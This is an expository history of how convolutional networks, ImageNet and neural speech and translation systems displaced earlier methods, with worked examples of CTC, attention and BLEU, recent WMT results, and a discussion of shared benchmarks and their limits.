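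AT&T soon built a system around convolutional networks to read bank cheques, and introduced it in cash machines in 1993. By the late 1990s it read more than 10 percent of all cheques in the United States. Other companies later used such networks for handwriting and faces, and Google used one to find faces and number plates to blur in Street View.

Most vision researchers still ignored these networks. Recognising digits on a plain background seemed too easy, and sceptics such as Malik wanted to see results on ordinary photographs. The evidence from such photographs was against the networks. LeCun and colleagues tested several on a set of 101 categories with 30 training photographs each. The traditional kind, trained from random weights, labelled 29.7 percent of the test photographs correctly. Better processing between the layers and a first round of training without labels raised this to 65.5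 percent, about the same as a popular method based on SIFT. A network with the better processing reached 62.9 percent even when its filters stayed random, which showed that learning the filters helped little with so few examples.

Researchers also disagreed about what counted as a contribution. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton recall in the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network provided no insight into how to design a vision system. Many researchers had also concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train from random weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors think this was a mistake, and that the networks had only lacked labelled data and computing power.

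In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber objects to the claim that the mainstream had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. In 2011, his own group's networks, running on graphics processors, had won a traffic-sign recognition competition with half the error rate of humans. This is good evidence that the method was already strong, but traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so the result left open how well the method would recognise objects such as bicycles and dogs.

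### Building ImageNet

PASCAL's 2010 competition had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. Fei-Fei Li's group wanted to cover most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how their collection, ImageNet, was built. By 2014 it contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

The categories came from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, which had merged synonyms and separated the senses of each word. The group searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the group added related words, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

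Search results contain many wrong images, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw each candidate image with a definition and voted on whether it showed the object. Deciding whether an image shows a cat takes few votes, but a reliable decision on a Burmese cat might take five. The group therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category and used these votes to estimate how much agreement the remaining images needed. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images from the competition, they found five wrong labels.

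The competition began in 2010 with 1,000 of the categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled training images and a set of unlabelled test images, 100,000 in most years. They sent their predictions to a server, and from 2011 the organisers kept the correct test labels secret. In 2012, to test finer distinctions, the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120.

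Each image had one official label, but many photographs showed several objects, so a program could name five categories per image and was counted as wrong only if none of them matched the label. The top-five error is the share of images the program got wrong.

### What AlexNet did in 2012

The winner of the first competition had a top-five error of 28.2 percent, and the 2011 winner about 25.8 percent. Both used designed features. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet and won with 15.3 percent. The runner-up, with 26.2 percent, used a refined visual vocabulary that recorded how image patches differed from typical ones instead of only counting them.

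The 15.3 percent error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error of 18.2 percent. This is a fairer measure of the design itself, and it is still 8 percentage points lower than the error of the runner-up, which also combined several classifiers.

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Its input was a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and its first layer had 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold mainly for video games. The whole network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of the network on each card.

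Most of the ingredients were not new.

| Ingredient | Origin | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, pooling and backpropagation | Research of the 1980s | Not measured separately |
| Units that turn negative values into zero | Nair and Hinton, 2010 | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example | Hinton's group, 2012 | Prevented much overfitting |
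| Shifted and mirrored copies of the training images | Common practice | Without it, the network would have had to be much smaller |
| A network split between two graphics cards | New in this form | 1.2 points less error than with a network of about half the size on one card |
| Competition between neighbouring filters | New, but similar to an earlier method | 1.2 points less error |
| Pooling over overlapping blocks | A change to standard pooling | 0.3 points less error |

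Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training images that do not help with new ones. It was a serious danger for a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images. Dropout reduces overfitting because no unit can depend on particular other units being active.

The gains in the last three rows add up to 2.7 points, and the first of them partly reflects a larger network. Even if the gains are independent, they explain only about a third of the 8-point lead. The rest came from older ideas, fast code for graphics cards and a much larger set of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky and his co-authors call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Nobody ran a comparison that gave designed features the same effort and computing power, so it is less clear how far those features could have improved with more data.

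AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges in various directions and for patches of colour. The designers of SIFT and HOG had also chosen to measure edge directions, so they were right about the first step, but they lacked a good way to design the later ones. Removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers raised the share of wrong first guesses by about 2 percentage points.

At the workshop where the team presented the result, vision researchers wondered whether it would extend to finding objects within a larger scene. Within about two years, Ross Girshick, who had worked on deformable parts models, and his colleagues used a similar network to get the best results yet on PASCAL's object detection task. Girshick's group later proved that a parts model is itself a kind of convolutional network.

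### The error falls to 2 percent

| Year | Best top-five error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15.3% | AlexNet, 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks similar to AlexNet |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet, up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | A combination of several convolutional networks |
| 2017 | 2.3% | SENet, which adjusts the strength of each filter's output to the image |

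Much of the improvement came from deeper networks. Simply adding layers had stopped working after a few dozen, because very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their training images. In ResNet, from Microsoft, each small group of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. A group that isn't useful can output zeros and pass its input on unchanged, and the error signal has a direct route back to the early layers.

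Andrej Karpathy, one of the competition's organisers, practised on several hundred images and then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1 percent. From 2015, the winning systems had lower errors than his. This does not mean they saw better than people in general, because the test rewards knowledge of 1,000 specific categories, including 120 breeds of dog that few people can tell apart. In 2017, 29 of the 38 teams had errors below 5 percent, and the organisers ended the competition that year.

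### Vision in 2025 and 2026

The best image classifiers' first guess now matches ImageNet's official label for about 91 percent of images, compared with roughly 60 percent for AlexNet. Classifiers have little left to gain on this test, since many of the images where they still differ from the label show several objects or have debatable labels.

General-purpose models released in 2025 and 2026 accept photographs as well as text. They can describe a scene such as Malik's street musician in full sentences and answer questions about it, whereas earlier systems chose among 1,000 labels. But in 2025 leading models still made elementary mistakes when a picture differed from what is typical. When shown a photograph of a dog edited to have five legs, they usually counted four. They also often misread the time on clocks with hands, although they easily recognised the object as a clock.

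## Neural networks replace the statistical models in speech and translation

When AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, neural networks had already cut error rates in speech recognition by up to a third. These networks worked within systems based on hidden Markov models, which most recognisers kept for several more years. Translation changed later but faster, with neural systems competing with phrase-based ones by 2015 and Google beginning to switch to them in 2016.

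### A network inside a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model requires the probability of each sound in each state. By the 2000s, most recognisers calculated these probabilities with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the usual measurements for a state as a sum of bell curves. In the hybrid system, a neural network calculates them instead, and the rest of the recogniser stays the same.

The network is a classifier. It takes in a short stretch of sound and gives a probability to each state, P(state | sound), but the Viterbi search needs P(sound | state). Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

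P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state, so the program only has to divide the network's output for each state by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose silence makes up 40 percent of the frames and *s* makes up 5 percent. For a faint hiss, the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and *s* a probability of 0.3. Dividing gives 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for silence and 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 for *s*, so the hiss is much stronger evidence for *s* than for silence, even though the network gave silence the higher probability.

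Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan developed this method around 1990. Their networks usually had one layer between input and output and distinguished a few dozen phonemes, regardless of context. These networks were roughly as good as Gaussian mixtures, so other laboratories had little reason to switch. The networks of 2010 had many layers and distinguished thousands of states. Reddy and his co-authors point out that these states were the groups of phonemes in context that earlier researchers had worked out for Gaussian mixtures.

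Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft published the most striking result in 2011. Their network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 output states. On recorded telephone conversations, it reduced the word error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The following year, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google published a joint comparison:

| Test | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a neural network | Reduction |
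|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Microsoft) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Voice search, share of whole queries wrong (Microsoft and Toronto) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Voice input (Google) | 5,870 | 16.0%, with far more training speech | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube videos (Google) | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

The gain depended heavily on the baseline. IBM had tuned its broadcast news recogniser for years, while Microsoft's 27.4 percent came from a fairly simple system that did not adapt to each speaker. Gaussian mixtures reached 18.6 percent on the same conversations with speaker adaptation, several passes over each recording and 2,000 hours of training speech. The network matched that with a single pass over each recording and less than a sixth of the training speech.

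Reddy and his co-authors add that researchers then went back to simpler measurements of the sound. Some of the processing designed over 30 years helped Gaussian mixtures but discarded information that a network could use.

### Training without the Markov model

The hybrid still needed a pronunciation dictionary, a list of states, and a label for every training frame. Developers usually got the labels by first building a complete Gaussian recogniser. End-to-end training removes these requirements because the network learns directly from recordings and their transcripts.

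The difficulty is that a transcript does not show when each letter occurs. Alex Graves and colleagues solved this in 2006 with a method called connectionist temporal classification. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. The program turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. (A double letter, as in "hello", needs a blank in the middle.)

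Suppose the word is "at", the recording has three frames, and the network's output is:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five sequences produce "at": *a a t*, *a t t*, *a blank t*, *blank a t* and *a t blank*. Their probabilities are 0.147, 0.147, 0.196, 0.042 and 0.042, for a total of 0.574. Training changes the weights to raise this total, without anyone deciding which of the five is right. For long recordings, the program adds up the probabilities efficiently with a calculation much like the one in the Baum-Welch algorithm.

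This method treats the outputs for different frames as independent of one another, given the recording, so it works better with a separate language model. A second kind of end-to-end recogniser writes the transcript one letter or word fragment at a time, taking into account what it has already written. William Chan and colleagues tried this on Google voice searches in 2015. Its word error rate was 14.1 percent, or 10.3 percent with a language model, compared with 8.0 percent for the best hybrid. Two years later, with 12,500 hours of training speech, an improved version at Google reached 5.6 percent and the conventional system 6.7 percent. As with Candide and Systran, the method that did worse in the first comparison had more room to improve.

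### From phrases to an encoder and a decoder

In translation too, neural networks began as components of statistical systems. Saphra and colleagues date the first use to 2006, when Holger Schwenk and colleagues added a neural language model to one. The idea attracted little interest until 2014, when a paper by Jacob Devlin and colleagues on a similar combination won a major award. By then, Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom had revived an idea from 1997, that neural networks could do the whole translation.

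This design has two parts. To translate "The green witch arrived", the encoder reads one word at a time and updates a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers after each. The list after "arrived" represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from this list and gives a probability to every word in its Spanish vocabulary. If *llegó* is the most probable, the program writes it down and feeds it back into the decoder, which then calculates probabilities for the second word, and so on until the decoder predicts the end of the sentence. In symbols,

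P(Spanish | English) = P(llegó | English) × P(la | llegó, English) × P(bruja | llegó la, English) × …

IBM had avoided this direct probability because its translation models gave too much of it to jumbled sentences. The decoder does this less because it is itself a language model, which predicts each word from the source sentence and the words before it.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google used five such networks together to translate English news into French. The networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. The first English words then came last, just before the decoder began producing the French. This suggests that the encoder was losing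 information, which is not surprising when a 50-word sentence has to fit into a list of the same length as the one used for a four-word sentence.

### Attention in one sentence

In work first released in 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck with a method called attention. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every word of the original sentence, and the decoder uses all of these lists when it writes each word of the translation.

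Suppose the decoder has written "Llegó la bruja". A small network compares the decoder's current state with the list for each English word and gives each a score, say 0 for "The", 3 for "green", 1 for "witch" and 0 for "arrived". The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all words

Here the sum is 1 + 20.1 + 2.7 + 1 = 24.8, so "green" gets 20.1 / 24.8 = 0.81. The program then multiplies each word's list by its weight and adds up the results. This gives the decoder a single list that comes mostly from "green", and it predicts *verde*. With invented figures, the weights for the whole sentence might be:

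| | The | green | witch | arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llegó | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| la | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| bruja | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| verde | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The row for *la* has a large weight on "witch" because the article has to match a feminine noun. The table resembles one of IBM's word alignments, but nobody estimates it as a separate step. Backpropagation trains the scoring network together with the encoder and decoder, since better weights lead to better predictions of the next word.

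In Bahdanau's tests on English and French, attention raised the network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. Most of the remaining gap came from rare words, because the network knew only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

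### The switch in 2015 and 2016

At the 2015 WMT contest, human judges ranked a neural system from Montreal joint first in English-German translation with a syntax-based statistical system from Edinburgh. Statistical systems still won most of the other language pairs.

The Edinburgh group then moved to neural networks and entered them for eight translation directions in 2016. In seven, judges rated its system best or joint best among those trained only on the organisers' data. Two additions to Bahdanau's design had helped a great deal. The group split rare words into frequent fragments, such as "witch" and "craft". It also found a way to use text in only one language, which had been a strength of statistical systems. To improve English-German translation, for example, it used a German-English system to translate ordinary German text into English. The English-German system then learned from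 the resulting pairs of imperfect English and good German as if they were parallel text.

Google introduced neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. It reported that the new system reduced errors by 60 percent on average. This figure measures how much of the gap in ratings between the old phrase-based system and human translators the new system closed, not the share of mistakes it eliminated. People rated translations of isolated, fairly simple sentences from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the new system 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed 88 percent of the gap. For Chinese to English, it closed 60 percent.

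In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which uses attention throughout. During training it can process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits graphics processors. Research on statistical translation declined quickly.

### Fluent nonsense from too little data

In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles published the best-known evidence that neural translation systems did not always outperform phrase-based ones. They trained both kinds of system on English-Spanish datasets of different sizes and compared their BLEU scores.

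| Words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 30.4, with a larger language model |

When trained on the smallest collection, the neural system turned a phrase about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into good Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. It had learned to write Spanish before it had learned to translate. Unfamiliar subjects caused the same kind of failure. A German-English system trained only on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". Phrase-based systems made clumsier mistakes, but they often left unknown words untranslated, so a reader could see that something was wrong.

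Part of the weakness came from the systems' settings. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed in 2019 that, with smaller vocabularies and other adjustments, neural systems could outperform phrase-based ones using far less text than Koehn and Knowles had needed. Later systems also trained on many languages at once, so text in related languages could improve translation for a language with little parallel text.

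### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its recogniser had equalled professional transcribers on telephone conversations, both with a word error rate of 5.9 percent. IBM then had other transcribers work more carefully on the same recordings, and their error rate was 5.1 percent. Microsoft's system reached that rate in 2017. Both companies' systems still combined neural networks with hidden Markov models.

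Since then the best systems have become end-to-end, and they handle far more varied recordings. On the public English ranking whose leader averaged 5.42 percent, the most accurate systems have generally used a large language model to write the text, while those based on Graves's 2006 method have been less accurate but much faster. Companies are also covering more languages with a single model. *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, 2026) describes a Meta model that was trained on more than 70 languages and is meant for live captions and recordings with several speakers.

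Distant microphones and overlapping voices remain hard, as in the dinner-party recordings. Word error rate also doesn't measure how serious an error is. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 percent of the transcripts from Whisper, a widely used OpenAI model, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The organisers of WMT25 found such invented text when they used Whisper to transcribe YouTube clips for their translation test.

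Recognition errors then carry over into translation. Kocmi and colleagues report that the best English-Estonian system at WMT25 scored 71 out of 100 on these clips, 83 on news and 89 on social media posts. The organisers had selected all three for difficulty. The system scored 97 on fiction, which they had not selected that way, so that score is not a fair comparison.

Live translation adds the problem of delay. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), a version Google began to release on 2 December 2026 starts speaking after 1.83 seconds in Google's tests, compared with 3.20 seconds for the previous model. But later in the same recordings, each translated word arrives further behind the original than before.

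### Translation in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models now lead in translation, although nobody built them mainly for that. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine of eleven language pairs. At WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. In the WMT26 human ratings, as listed by LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average rank of 4.8, ahead of Qwen-MT-Lumen, a specialised translation model, at 6.8 and GPT-5.5 at 8.6.

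For the WMT25 ratings, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Each language had different annotators, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| English into | Best system | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

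A system that scores higher than the human reference does not necessarily translate better than every human. Professional translators wrote the references, but without the repeated checking that a published book or a sworn translation gets. The annotators may also have preferred the machine's style.

Results for Egyptian Arabic varied widely. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and half of the 18 that annotators rated scored below 4. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, systems often wrote Swahili. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, but the human translation scored no better and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so it is unclear how reliable these scores are. Such tests leave out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Researchers still write translation rules for some small languages. The conference programme on Machine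 Translate's *WMT26* page includes a system for Northern Sami and English that its developer built from dictionaries and rules.

Automatic scores can be misleading. At WMT25, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores for nearly every language pair, but human judges put it between eighth and twelfth for Japanese. Its developers had trained it to do well on similar scores. Newer tests often use language models as judges. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) used two language models to score translations of WMT26 texts. The general-purpose models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got 89.5 and 89.2, while the commercial service Microsoft Translator got 66.5. A second scoring method also put the general-purpose models far ahead. The two methods agreed much less on translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 on one and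 71.8 on the other. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the best overall average on the first method, was also one of that method's two judges.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. When ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same Chinese and English translations for Tencent, their scores for a single translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different rating methods rank the same systems differently, and that machine translations now score higher than the human reference on accuracy.

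Everyday use is a harder test. The Tencent team checked 5,000 of its previous model's translations of real-world material and found at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent. The new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43 percent, but many translations would still need correcting.

Human editing still seems to help. On WMT26 texts, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* gave machine translations that people had edited an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine system. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. A program did the ranking and may favour polished text, but the result fits what Bar-Hillel wanted in 1960, which was for machines to write drafts for human editors.

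## Shared tests as the means by which a new method won

Hidden Markov models and convolutional networks both won over sceptics by doing well on tests that everyone in the field could see. Speech researchers compared systems on DARPA's recordings, and vision researchers on ImageNet's photographs. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task method, in which researchers share a dataset and a fixed scoring rule, together called a benchmark, and a neutral party runs a hidden test.

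### How a common task works

DARPA's speech programme of the late 1980s shows the steps.

1. The funder picks a task that is narrow enough to score, such as transcribing sentences about naval resources, and a measure, such as word error rate.
2. It pays for recordings with transcripts and gives most of them to every team as training data.
3. A neutral party keeps the rest secret. DARPA used the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory.
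4. Each team runs its program on the test recordings, and the neutral party scores all the results in the same way.
5. The funder publishes the scores, and the teams explain their methods to one another.

These rules address faults in earlier tests. In 1954 the Georgetown linguists knew which sentences their program would translate. In 1976 ARPA's contractors used grammars of very different difficulty, which made Harpy's lead hard to interpret.

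Parts of the method are much older. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces many of the method's principles to Bill Highleyman, who wrote a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers.

### Wayne's programme and Pierce's charge

Accounts differ on how DARPA came to use shared tests. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) credits a programme manager, Allen Sears, who had a small budget in 1985 and wanted to measure what the money achieved. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, then organised the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from Bolt Beranek and Newman. The hidden Markov model got slightly more words right, and it won clearly the next year, when five more teams took part. Liberman's 2010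 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, instead stresses the example of Jelinek's group at IBM, which had long compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets.

The contests probably sped up a change already under way. AT&T and Bolt Beranek and Newman had adopted hidden Markov models some years earlier, and Carnegie Mellon finished Sphinx, which also used them, in 1987.

DARPA also had to answer John Pierce's 1969 letter, which accused speech researchers of attracting money through "deceit" and "glamour" and called a typical project "an experience, not an experiment". A common task makes it much easier to run an experiment. If two systems train on the same recordings and differ in one respect, the gap between their scores is evidence of that difference's effect. An official who cannot follow the mathematics can still see whether the error rate is falling. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute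 to Wayne, thinks no other sort of programme could have found funding at the time, at least in America.

At first many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But according to Liberman, the shared tests let new groups enter the field without collecting their own data, and proof of gradual progress kept the money coming for decades before there was a very successful product. Many small improvements accumulated until speech recognition and translation were usable, without the basic science that Pierce had wanted to come first.

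The statistician David Donoho calls the common task method, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He observes that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied the method systematically. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because tasks with clear right answers are easier both to score and to learn from examples. Donoho also reports a rule of thumb that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the data. At 10 percent a year, an error rate of 20 percent falls to 7 percent in ten years, although the improvement in any single year is too small to look like a breakthrough.

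In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, who had worked on formal grammars, recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that the statistical approach could not be useful. He began to appreciate it about five years later, partly through DARPA's meetings. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks the stigma attached to neural networks might have lasted many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

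### BLEU in three translations

Word error rate works well because a recording usually has one correct transcript. A sentence has many correct translations, so in the early 1990s DARPA paid people to judge the output of translation systems. At 15 minutes a passage, one judge needs 25 hours to judge 100 passages from one system.

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more human references automatically:

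BLEU = 100 × L × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. A word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a program gains nothing by repeating "the". L lowers the score of a translation shorter than the reference, so that a program cannot raise its score by leaving out every doubtful word. It is e^(1 − r/c) for such a translation and 1 otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation.

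Suppose the reference is "the green witch arrived at the house last night".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the green witch arrived at house last night | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 61 |
| the green witch arrived at the house last week | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 86 |
| last night the green witch came to the house | 7/9 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

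In the first row, the four shares multiply to 0.229. Its fourth root is 0.69, and the missing word reduces this to 0.61. The second translation gets the time wrong but has the highest score. The third is a good translation but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

Such accidents matter less in practice because the program adds up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the shares. A developer could change a system and have a score the same day. A tuning program could also try thousands of settings and keep the best, which nobody could have done with human judges.

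### What 13,000 papers show

In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky looked for the effects of government-run evaluations in researchers' careers. They used about 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and dropped the few from before 1980.

A statistical program found 100 groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. Two senior researchers labelled these groups and discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as lists of pronouns. A paper belonged to a topic if the topic accounted for at least a tenth of it, and its authors then belonged to the topic too. For each year, the researchers counted how many people worked on each pair of topics. Years with similar patterns formed four periods:

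| Period | Typical work |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Grammars, language understanding, dialogue |
| 1989–1994 | Government-run evaluations |
| 1995–2001 | No stable pattern |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, parsing, information extraction |

The second period had two main evaluations besides DARPA's workshops. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read texts and filled in forms about the events described in the texts. Only groups that took the test could attend the conferences. In the Air Travel Information System task, programs answered spoken questions about flights and fares.

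Anderson and colleagues then followed individual authors from one three-year window to the next. Around 1990, people moved from older linguistic topics into the government tasks, and some went on to probabilistic methods. The researchers also measured the share of authors who stayed, dividing the number who published in both of two successive windows by the number who published in either. This share jumped during the evaluations and fell when they ended, but stayed above its earlier level.

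Of the 50 most productive authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition. Sixteen of them never published there again after the evaluations ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by shifting their work towards written language.

The paper concludes that the evaluations "caused" the influx of speech researchers and formed a bridge to modern probabilistic work. Its data are good evidence of who moved where and when, but weaker evidence of cause, because there was no similar field without evaluations to compare. DARPA strongly encouraged the people it funded to attend its workshops, and the archive includes the workshop papers, so part of the influx was established speech researchers publishing in a new place. The funding and the evaluations also arrived together, and the study cannot separate their effects. Faster computers and IBM's papers on translation appeared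 in the same years.

When people first moved from the Message Understanding Conferences into the "probabilistic methods" group, that group's papers were mainly about evaluation measures and experimental methods. So the evaluations at first led people towards the study of testing at least as much as towards probability. A stronger study would compare several fields or countries that introduced shared tests at different dates.

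### Scores that mislead

A score can favour one family of systems. A statistical translator picks word sequences that are common in human translations, and its developers often set its weights to maximise BLEU. A rule-based program may choose equally correct words that are not in the reference translation. This probably helps explain why Systran did much better with human judges at the 2006 WMT contest than on automatic scores. But BLEU's bias is unlikely to explain all of the success of statistical translation, since Google also replaced Systran with a statistical system in its own public service at about that time.

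Developers can also tune a system to the test, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did with automatic scores before WMT25. Even when nobody intends this, repeated use of a test set lets some systems win by luck. Suppose 100 programs would each get 80 percent of all possible questions right, and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.3 points, and the best of the 100 will score about 83 percent. A researcher who tries 100 such versions and publishes the best one will report a gain of about 3 points that is due entirely to chance.

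According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score is a good estimate of performance on new cases only if the developers have not used the test examples, the examples are a random sample of the cases in question, and there are enough of them. They relax these conditions somewhat, but add others for broader claims. To conclude from ImageNet that programs are getting better at classifying images in general, one must also show that the results hold for other collections of photographs, and that ImageNet's categories and labels represent the general task well.

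Many recent benchmarks lack this kind of support. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in alignment benchmarks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

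One example is a set of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle large numbers. One way to find such flaws in a test is to check whether scores on tests of the same ability agree with one another more closely than with scores on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 benchmarks. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the centre of machine learning research, cites evidence that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the merits of the methods.

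### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks brought rapid progress, but they complain that the field then became a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. They estimated how many papers appeared on different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. The number on neural networks grew sharply from 2013, while the number on alternatives, such as support vector machines and decision trees, stayed roughly flat.

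Part of their explanation is that when a paper needs a record score, the safest choice for a researcher's career is to make a small change to the current winner. They also note that earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 80 percent with a thousand examples and 90 percent with a million, while another reaches 60 and 95 percent. The plot shows that the first is better when data is scarce, but a table of final scores shows only that the second won. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticism, repeats the point that these tests suit neural networks, because developers can reliably raise a network's score by making the network larger.

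Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. Throughout the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed on benchmarks and still pursued many kinds of model, which were about equally accurate on the data and computers of the time. The variety shrank when neural networks could make far better use of graphics processors and large datasets than other models could, and when the companies that owned both came to lead the research. Researchers may also have moved to neural networks because they worked better. No one can say how well the alternatives would do now with the same investment.

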